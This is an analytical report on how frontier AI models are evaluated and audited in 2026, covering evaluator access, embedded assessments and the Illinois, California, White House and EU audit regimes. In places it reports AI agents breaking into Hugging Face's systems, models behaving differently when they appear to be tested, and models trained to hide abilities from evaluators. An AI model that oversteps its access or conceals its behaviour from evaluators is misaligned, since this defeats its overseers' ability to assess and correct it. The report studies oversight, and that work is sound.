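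The researchers call their mapping preliminary because they could see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers also write the system cards used in the count, so an outside evaluation that a developer commissioned but left out of its card would not appear. The count gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert testing, so the 68% figure does not measure developers' share of the effort or of the dangerous findings.

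System cards also don't include all the work that outsiders do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, drew on 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources. It describes the developers' own reporting as sparse and often superficial. Outsiders can study a public model without an invitation, but only after its release.

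### What can an evaluator see?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define this exactly, so the paper proposes three levels.

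| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step-changes in ability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

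Giving evaluators more access mainly reduces false passes. A model that refuses dangerous requests may look harmless even though someone who got around the refusals could get real help from it. To test for this, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse, with the developer's filters switched off. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, also helps because it can show whether the model failed at a task or declined to do it.

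Limits on the number of requests can also keep evaluators from seeing what a model can do. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, an evaluator who can try only 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Criminals using the released model may be able to try as often as they like.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. With several weeks, they can design tests for that particular model, fix faults in the tests and run them again. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The UK's AISI also had less than a week, so public funding does not guarantee an evaluator more time.

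Some evaluators now publish what they were able to see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, lists the evidence its reviewers had, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark where their conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't check. A CE mark includes no information about the evidence behind it.

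Secrecy also limits who inside an evaluator can check its work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer, but a colleague who might have noticed a mistake may not know that the evaluation exists. The FDA caught laboratories copying data because its staff could compare reports from many companies, and such comparisons are harder when staff can't see each other's evaluations.

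METR avoids part of this problem by assessing several companies at once. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and could disclose in the public report only the non-public information that the companies approved. Because the exercise covers companies rather than individual releases, it can include models that never go on sale.

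Developers have a security reason to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, and list risks such as theft of the model and stolen login details. The theft of METR's key shows these worries are reasonable, although the key gave access only to public models and METR found no sign that the thieves had reached sensitive information. Better security at evaluators would weaken this reason for refusing access.

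### Working inside the developer's offices

In 2026 developers began to let evaluators work on their premises, an arrangement both sides call embedded assessment. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic then let in a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members and uses the company's equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

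OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms of these and earlier visits differ widely.

| Assessment | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems for monitoring AI agents | Short public summary; full report to Anthropic |
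| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | One incident; no use of the main model involved | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Described as "employee-like" | Anthropic can redact certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Agreed scope; pre-approved staff contacts | Apollo may publicly explain its limits |
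| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models, tests and records | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

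The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because Transluce will examine at least one such model. If Transluce found a dangerous tendency in that model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

Several researchers think OpenAI has broken its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to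 deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

A rule that brings the company into conversations with unapproved staff is likely to discourage the people an investigator most needs to hear from. PIP's employees knew about the unapproved gel for years while auditors visited the factory.

Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may also become reluctant to report problems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who calls embedding auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that friendships make criticism harder, but says that auditors need access to people more than to documents. Evaluators who keep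 away from staff may therefore miss problems.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the inquiry in enough detail to show where it depended on OpenAI.

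The three evaluators took no payment. OpenAI gave them free credits for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth in six days on its premises. They spent most of the credits on AI agents that read far more material than three people could have. The credits attracted attention because a model from the same family had taken part in the attack, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

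Wijk and colleagues report that they found no case in which the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. They also found that the model often accepted at face value the reasoning of the agents whose records it was summarising, so their account may be too charitable to those agents.

METR could probably have paid for the $400,000 in credits, which is less than 0.6% of the $71 million in commitments it had just raised. Paying would have removed one favour from the relationship, but METR could not have bought the rest of what it needed. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast the team could use the model, handed over internal records and made nine researchers available for questions. The team could not use the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

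The records are the clearest example of how much an inquiry can depend on what the developer selects. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which it chose by searching for signs of the break-in. To test this set, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of messages that the agents had sent one another and looked in it for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and could trace about a quarter.

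OpenAI then provided a set of 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in their final collection account for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They do not suggest that OpenAI had hidden anything. But the team originally planned to spend two days on site, and if the company had not invited them back twice, the published account would have relied on a small and unrepresentative part of the evidence.

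OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and agreed the list of questions. Six of the seven questions resembled those in a guide METR had already published for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh. The agreement left out three topics from the guide, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

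The resulting 91-page report was hardly flattering about the agents, which counts against the idea that free credits led to a favourable account. But the agreed questions were about what the agents did, and the excluded ones were mostly about how well the company had managed them. Even if an evaluator answers every agreed question honestly, the public may not get the answers most likely to embarrass the company.

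Before publication, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It also commented on the draft, and Wijk and colleagues changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They state that, except where they note it in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI published its own report the same day, which they had not seen beforehand.

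### Repair and fitting to the test

Evaluators also help developers improve the models and tests they assess. The Frontier Model Forum describes outsiders checking a developer's own evaluations, testing the model with their own methods, and adding expertise or capacity the developer lacks. It says reviews of test methods are most useful early, when the developer can still change the design. The same argument supports early FDA advice on a clinical trial.

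Designing a test for a developer is closer to consultancy. If an organisation designed a developer's test for biological weapons risk and later confirmed that the developer's testing was sound, it would be judging its own work, as some advisers at the European Medicines Agency did. Joint research raises a milder version of the same problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has worked with OpenAI on stress-testing the company's training methods for preventing covert misbehaviour. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's models try to undermine such controls. The earlier work should help its staff know where to look, but they may find it harder to conclude that the methods they studied don't work.

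Developers commonly give outside evaluators an early version of a model. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions since GPT-4, with outside teams applying their own methods. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page describes a recent assessment of GPT-5.6 that covered deception and sabotage and included pre-release versions. Early testing leaves time for fixes, but the released model may behave differently after further training. Testing the final version avoids that problem and leaves almost no time to fix anything. Evaluators would ideally test both versions, though that is difficult in less than a week.

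Sharing findings before release can make a model safer. METR's March exercise at Anthropic found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and METR (2026) reports that some now have fixes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for such fixes before they publish. A delay is sensible where publication would show attackers an open weakness. But if the report described only the corrected model, the record would look as clean as TÜV Austria's pass rate, and readers would not learn how much the developer had missed.

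To tell whether a developer has repaired a model or only fitted it to the test, an evaluator needs tests the developer has not seen. Suppose there are 200 ways round a safeguard, an evaluator reports 20 of them, and the developer blocks only those 20. Repeating the test would find nothing wrong, although the other 180 would still work. If the evaluator drew a new 20 at random from the 200, about 18 would succeed. Had the developer fixed a common cause, most of the new attempts would fail.

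A developer can fit a model to a test without meaning to cheat. Its engineers work on the failures they know about, and when an evaluator tests an unreleased model, the questions pass through the developer's computers. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026, has tried to avoid this problem in a pilot with Google DeepMind. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts in the pilot. Google's researchers expect hiding the prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

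Government institutes may also know things a developer doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum says outside testing is particularly helpful in classified fields, where the developer may lack the necessary data or expertise. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model to pass them. But the institute must tell the developer enough about a failure for the developer's engineers to fix the cause, and each detail it reveals about a question makes that question less useful for the next test. The institute therefore needs a supply of new questions, as does any private evaluator that gives its findings to developers.

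New questions don't stop models from behaving differently under test. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour on the same task according to who appeared to be using them. Krywko describes the differences as small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work at AI labs, and an evaluator could easily look like one of them. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer do, so even an evaluator who can read all of a model's reasoning may not notice the effect.

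Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour in ordinary use, when nothing suggests that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that such sampling would not reveal new problems before they happen. It is also impossible before release unless the developer's own staff already use the model and the developer lets outsiders read the records.

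## Who picks the auditor under the AI laws and agreements of 2026?

Until 2026, AI developers mostly used outside evaluators voluntarily. That year, American lawmakers and the White House began to make outside assessment a legal duty or a public promise. A European code of practice already called for it. All of these arrangements let the developer choose the assessor.

Illinois has the strictest American rule, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the act made Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, so a company that builds an equally dangerous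 model with less computation can avoid them. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither state requires audits, according to the law firm Cooley.

California added two laws on 9 September. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. AB 1405 covers the registration of AI auditors.

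On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies promised outside audits, but that the accord creates no new legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce serious risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to outside evaluation, with two exceptions.

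| | Illinois act | California SB 813 | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside assessment compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No, but six companies have promised it | For signatories, with two exceptions |
| Who selects the assessor? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may | The developer may, at market rates | Not specified | Left to the parties |
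| Who decides whether the assessor is qualified? | The developer, under a general legal standard | A state agency | The developer | The developer, under the code's criteria |
| What counts as a conflict of interest? | A financial interest in the other party; pay tied to results | Pay tied to results; operational or management dependence | Not defined | The evaluator must be independent |
| Who sees the report? | The public and the state, with redactions | No rule for individual reports | A committee of the company's board | The EU's AI Office |
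| What follows a bad finding? | Possible fines | Nothing automatic | The company is supposed to fix the problem | The developer reconsiders the risk; the Commission can intervene |

### What do the auditors check?

The Illinois audit mainly examines the developer's procedures rather than evaluating its model. Each year the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act. The developer's central duty under the act is to write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. But the developer decides how dangerous a model must be before extra safeguards apply.

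Suppose a developer's plan requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half the steps needed to make a biological weapon, and a new model completes 45%. An auditor who thinks the danger begins at 20% would probably still have to report that the developer had followed its plan. TÜV Rheinland defended its work at PIP in a similar way.

Auditing a company's procedures can still find things that testing a model can't. PIP's purchasing records contained the evidence of its fraud. A developer's internal messages might show that managers ignored a worrying test result, which an evaluator with access only to the model would never learn.

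According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the accord's signatories also agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which will assess whether the company's safety controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do.

In December the companies agreed on dates. Each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company may therefore choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor will presumably apply. There is no deadline for finishing the audits.

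California narrowed the scope of its bill before enacting it. In a draft that an Assembly committee analysed, the audits covered included checks of whether an AI system itself complied with state law, and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. IVOs must still show that they can assess a model's risks, so a developer could hire one for that work too.

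The European code is the only one of the four that clearly commits developers to outside tests of the model, so it is the most directly aimed at false passes.

### Who decides whether an auditor is good enough?

In Illinois the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is qualified, and the state keeps no list of approved auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If a developer hired an obviously unqualified firm, the attorney general could presumably argue that the required audit had never taken place, but only after the firm had done its work.

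The Illinois standard is also loose. Financial auditors have detailed professional rules, but OpenAI has pointed out that embedded assessors of AI have none yet. An accounting firm that hired a few AI safety specialists as contractors might meet the standard, and so might a small research group with no auditing experience.

California puts a public agency between the developer and the assessor. Its Government Operations Agency must publish the requirements for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) by 1 January 2028. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses and misleading audit reports.

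This power gives an IVO something to lose if it is lenient. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect IVOs regularly or reread a sample of their assessments, as European authorities must do with notified bodies. The agency may learn about a bad assessment only if somebody complains, and a developer with a favourable report has no reason to. The agency also doesn't have to insist on every criterion in the law, which only requires it to "consider" whether an applicant meets them.

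The California deadline falls on the day the first Illinois audits become due, so a developer that wanted to use an IVO for its first Illinois audit might not find one. Illinois doesn't require developers to use an IVO.

California's other new law has changed since its early drafts. The 2025 version would have set up an enrolment process for AI auditors and minimum standards for any audit that a state statute requires, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The version signed in September is titled "Artificial intelligence: auditors: registration", according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state can use registration to see who is working as an auditor, while designation as an IVO also involves judging whether the auditor is competent.

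The accord leaves the choice entirely to the companies. Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that assesses cybersecurity and AI controls for a fee. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on assessors' work.

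These rules would probably bring firms like Schellman more business and make it harder for small research groups to compete. The criticism of the accord is still correct, because an auditor that helped design a company's controls, or agreed to leave the company's main risks out of the contract, would satisfy the wording that the companies signed.

### Is it better to start with flexible rules?

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". A good argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which tests best reveal a dangerous ability, and a law that fixed today's methods could soon force auditors to do useless work. California's agency must instead review its criteria regularly and consult working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

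Europe had a shortage of notified bodies, the organizations that assess medical devices, after its 2017 reform. This supports starting with light entry requirements for AI assessors. Frontier AI has far fewer experienced assessors than medical devices had, so strict requirements might leave developers with nobody to hire.

The argument for waiting is much weaker for rules on independence. Lawmakers don't need to know how to test an AI model to stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, or to make companies disclose that they have dismissed an auditor. Accountants and notified bodies already work under such rules. Waiting would also make the rules harder to pass, because auditors and developers that have built a business around loose rules will lobby to keep them, as Italian towns fought to get back the right to choose their auditors.

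Some supporters present the accord as a first step, and others as sufficient in itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves room for later legislation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and thinks AI companies should police themselves.

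### What counts as a conflict of interest?

The Illinois act's two main rules on money bar a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the fee depend on the result. The first rule presumably covers shares and similar stakes, since the act expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit. The second stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report.

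Neither rule stops the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract. Suppose an audit costs $2 million, the auditor expects to keep the client for five years, and half of each fee is profit. A harsh first report could cost the auditor $4 million in later profit, even though its fee for that report was fixed in advance. A yearly audit always creates this incentive when the client can change auditors freely. The act does not require a developer to explain why it replaced an auditor, or to disclose that it dismissed one before the report was finished.

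The act also doesn't say whether free computing credits are a financial interest. Under its wording, an auditor could sell the developer unrelated consulting, or even help write the safety plan it will later audit, unless a court decided that this made the audit not "independent". The audit report must list the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on the audit, so readers may learn about some of these conflicts.

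The EU's Digital Services Act has a fuller rule. It makes the largest online platforms hire independent auditors every year, and Cooley compares these audits to the Illinois ones. Here too, the platforms choose and pay their auditors. But an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so for the next 12, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These limits reduce what an auditor can lose by being strict, but they don't remove the problem, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed.

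California also bans fees that depend on the result. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", a limit meant to prevent a developer from hiding a reward in an inflated fee. But market rates can also be too low, as they were in Gujarat, and this could happen in California if most developers shop for cheap assessments. The agency can guard against this only if it treats "reasonable" as a minimum as well as a maximum.

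SB 813 requires an IVO's operations and management to be independent of the company it assesses. It is less strict about finances, requiring only that the IVO ensure financial relationships don't affect its judgement. A small IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer could argue that it met this standard. IVOs must also tell the agency and the legislature each year about funding changes that affect their independence. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are stricter about financial dependence.

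Coaching could become a problem before the first official audits take place. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. This may well make a developer safer, but the act doesn't require the developer to publish the result or prevent the same firm from doing the official audit afterwards. A developer could hold trial audits with two firms and hire the one that found fewer problems for the official one.

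European guidance prevents this for medical devices by limiting what notified bodies may do before an application. Illinois could do something similar by requiring developers to disclose trial audits, or by barring the firm that ran one from doing the official audit. But requiring disclosure might discourage some companies from looking for problems early.

Even developers that want to be safe have a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks, and that the findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, before the audits begin.

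### Who sees the findings?

An Illinois auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including the full versions of documents the developer published with redactions. This is more than most outside evaluators get now, and the developer has no general right to refuse. But the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and keeping materials. These restrictions protect trade secrets and help prevent model theft. They also make a back-check harder, because an auditor that leaves without notes or copies can't later show another team what it saw.

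Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

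The officials who enforce the law may therefore see no more than the public does. If they ask for the report, the developer can apply the same redactions. The act exempts any unredacted copies that officials hold from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected them to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. Medical device regulators, by contrast, can read the assessor's files.

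Unlike a CE mark, the Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information it examined, name the people who did the work, and be signed by the lead auditor. An official who doubted the auditors' qualifications could call them, as FDA staff did in the ADAS case.

The act protects employees who report dangers only if they are responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports to the state, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to the independent auditor. An employee who told the auditor what managers had hidden might have to rely on other laws for protection, even though the auditor would be on site asking questions.

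In California, the public will learn more about the assessors than about their findings. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its standards, methods, governance and funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any developer. A developer that hires an IVO could therefore publish a good report and keep a bad one private, as bond issuers could with ratings.

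Under the accord, the findings go to an independent committee of the company's board. The six companies aim for these committees to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to Stan. A board committee can be a serious check if its members are willing to confront management. But neither the public nor a rival company that might have the same problem will necessarily learn what the committee heard.

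### What happens after a bad finding?

No auditor under the two state laws or the accord can stop a developer from releasing a model. The Illinois audit happens once a year, regardless of when the developer releases models, so people will often be using a new model before an audit covers it. The audit resembles a notified body's yearly audit of a factory more than the approval of a device.

A bad report can still cost the developer money. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include breaking the company's own safety plan, so an auditor that reports a serious breach may give the state evidence to seek a penalty. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

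The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest. Such a small fine gives companies less to gain from a lenient auditor, but also less reason to fix the problems a strict one finds, as rare penalties did for most polluters in Gujarat. AI companies may care more about the report's publication than about the fine, since customers and investors can read it.

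Punishing developers for breaking their own plans will probably lead their lawyers to recommend vaguer ones. A promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to run a specific test with a specific threshold, but it also gives auditors less to check. The act limits how much developers can leave out by making them cover all ten topics.

The act has no penalty for an auditor that misses or hides a problem. Auditors will mostly risk their reputations, and a false pass will be discovered only after a visible incident. The state pools fees from large developers to administer the act, but does not use them to hire auditors.

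Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audits. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state agency has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. The accord, which creates no legal duties, presumably wouldn't count. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law against strong opposition from the Trump administration, which objects to state laws regulating AI developers.

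California came close to giving assessments much more legal weight. An early draft of SB 813 would have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The organisations would also have been able to withdraw certificates.

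Like a CE mark, that protection would have been worth the same whichever organisation certified the model, so developers would have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient one. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A judge or jury can ask how thorough the audit was, so a strict assessor's approval should be worth more in court than a lenient one's. However, fewer developers will hire an IVO, because an audit is optional and its legal benefit is uncertain.

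The federal government has used stronger powers outside any audit law. In May 2026 its testing centre, CAISI, expanded the agreements under which it evaluates developers' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers agree to these tests, but CAISI doesn't depend on them for fees. Fortune (2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market, then worked with the company on security before they became available again.

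A government that can withdraw a model has far more influence than an auditor that can only write a report. But in August the White House decided not to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The government could reasonably keep the test questions secret and still publish who tests a model, which risks they cover and what happens if the model fails. Outsiders could then tell whether the government treats all companies alike.

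### Europe's exceptions

A signatory to the European code must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already found acceptable. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

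Both exceptions have sensible purposes. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste the time of the very few evaluators, and a rule that nobody could satisfy would delay harmless models. The developer must justify using an exception in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. It must also explain its choice of any evaluator it uses.

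The first exception resembles the one that lets makers of modified high-risk devices avoid an expert panel, but here the developer decides whether it qualifies, and the AI Office can question that decision afterwards. The developer's tests may also be the only evidence that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one. If those tests missed a new ability, the results would also wrongly suggest that no outsider needed to look for it.

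The second exception depends on what the developer offers. Qualified evaluators might decline because they are busy, or because the developer gave them five days, weak access and the right to block publication. Either way, the public would see that no outsider tested the model. The AI Office could tell the two cases apart by reading the offer and asking the evaluators why they refused.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest models to test them but doesn't require outside testers.

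The Commission has much greater enforcement powers than Illinois. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Those experts are the only assessors in these arrangements whom a public authority can choose and send in without the developer's agreement. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

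## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which remedies would work?

Device makers and AI developers both choose the bodies that check them, but the two markets differ in ways that change how much harm this can do. The table lists six differences, with a judgement on whether each makes developer choice, developer payment or coaching more or less harmful in frontier AI than in medical devices.

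| Difference | Developer choice | Developer payment | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers and few assessors | Mixed | More harmful | More harmful |
| Immature tests | More harmful | More harmful | Mixed |
| Rapid product change | About the same | More harmful | Less harmful |
| Secrecy | More harmful | About the same | More harmful |
| Visibility of harm after release | Less harmful for common failures, more for rare disasters | Less harmful for common failures, more for rare disasters | About the same |
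| Behaviour that changes under test | About the same | About the same | More harmful |

### How the two markets differ

The EU has 51 notified bodies for medical devices, and a large one has hundreds of clients. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that dedicated safety evaluators, including government institutes, employ only a few hundred people. Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, so losing one client would hurt an AI auditor much more than a notified body. If six developers paid an auditor equal fees and it had no other income, each would provide about 17% of its income. Financial auditors typically treat getting 10% or 15% of their income from one client as a threat to independence. To stay below 15%, the AI auditor would have to earn at least 10% of its income elsewhere, and to stay below 10%, at least 40%.

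The shortage of assessors limits developers' ability to shop for a lenient one, although a lenient newcomer would know which developers to approach. The shortage also makes coaching riskier, because the few people who can test a model for biological weapons risk may well advise on a test and later judge the result. Some experts at the European Medicines Agency did both.

Laboratories have standard methods for checking whether a material poisons cells. AI evaluators have few agreed methods, so an assessor can be lenient without breaking any rule, and outsiders will find the leniency hard to prove. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and concludes that company-selected auditors are suitable only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standard. Early advice could help develop better tests, but advisers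 would have no standard for judging whether a test is too easy.

A knee implant may stay the same for years, but a developer can change the instructions, filters and tools around a model at any time. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Frequent reassessment gives an auditor more repeat business to lose. But advice has a better chance of improving an AI product than a medical device, because a developer can often fix a weakness quickly, while a device maker may need a new clinical trial.

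Secrecy does the most damage before a model is released, or when a company uses it only internally, because outsiders can't test it without the developer's permission. Payment matters less here, since evaluators who charge nothing need the same permission. Outsiders also can't see what advice an evaluator gave. After release, outsiders can test a public model much more easily than an implant inside a patient, because anyone can send the model requests.

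Some AI failures are easy to notice, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, and a lenient auditor would have reason to fear them. But a false pass on a model's ability to help build a weapon might be discovered only after an attack. Customers are also less likely to insist on strict assessment. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that people who buy electrical goods usually bear the risk themselves, while much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never chose to use it.

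An implant stays the same when it is inspected, but a model's behaviour can change, much as PIP's factory did when staff switched gels before announced audits. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that developers can prompt or train models to hide particular abilities. A model may also act differently under test without anyone intending it. Such changes could mislead even an honest, well-paid and randomly chosen assessor, so better rules on how assessors are chosen and paid would not solve the problem. Coaching could make it worse by helping a developer fit the next version to the test.

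### One audit contract

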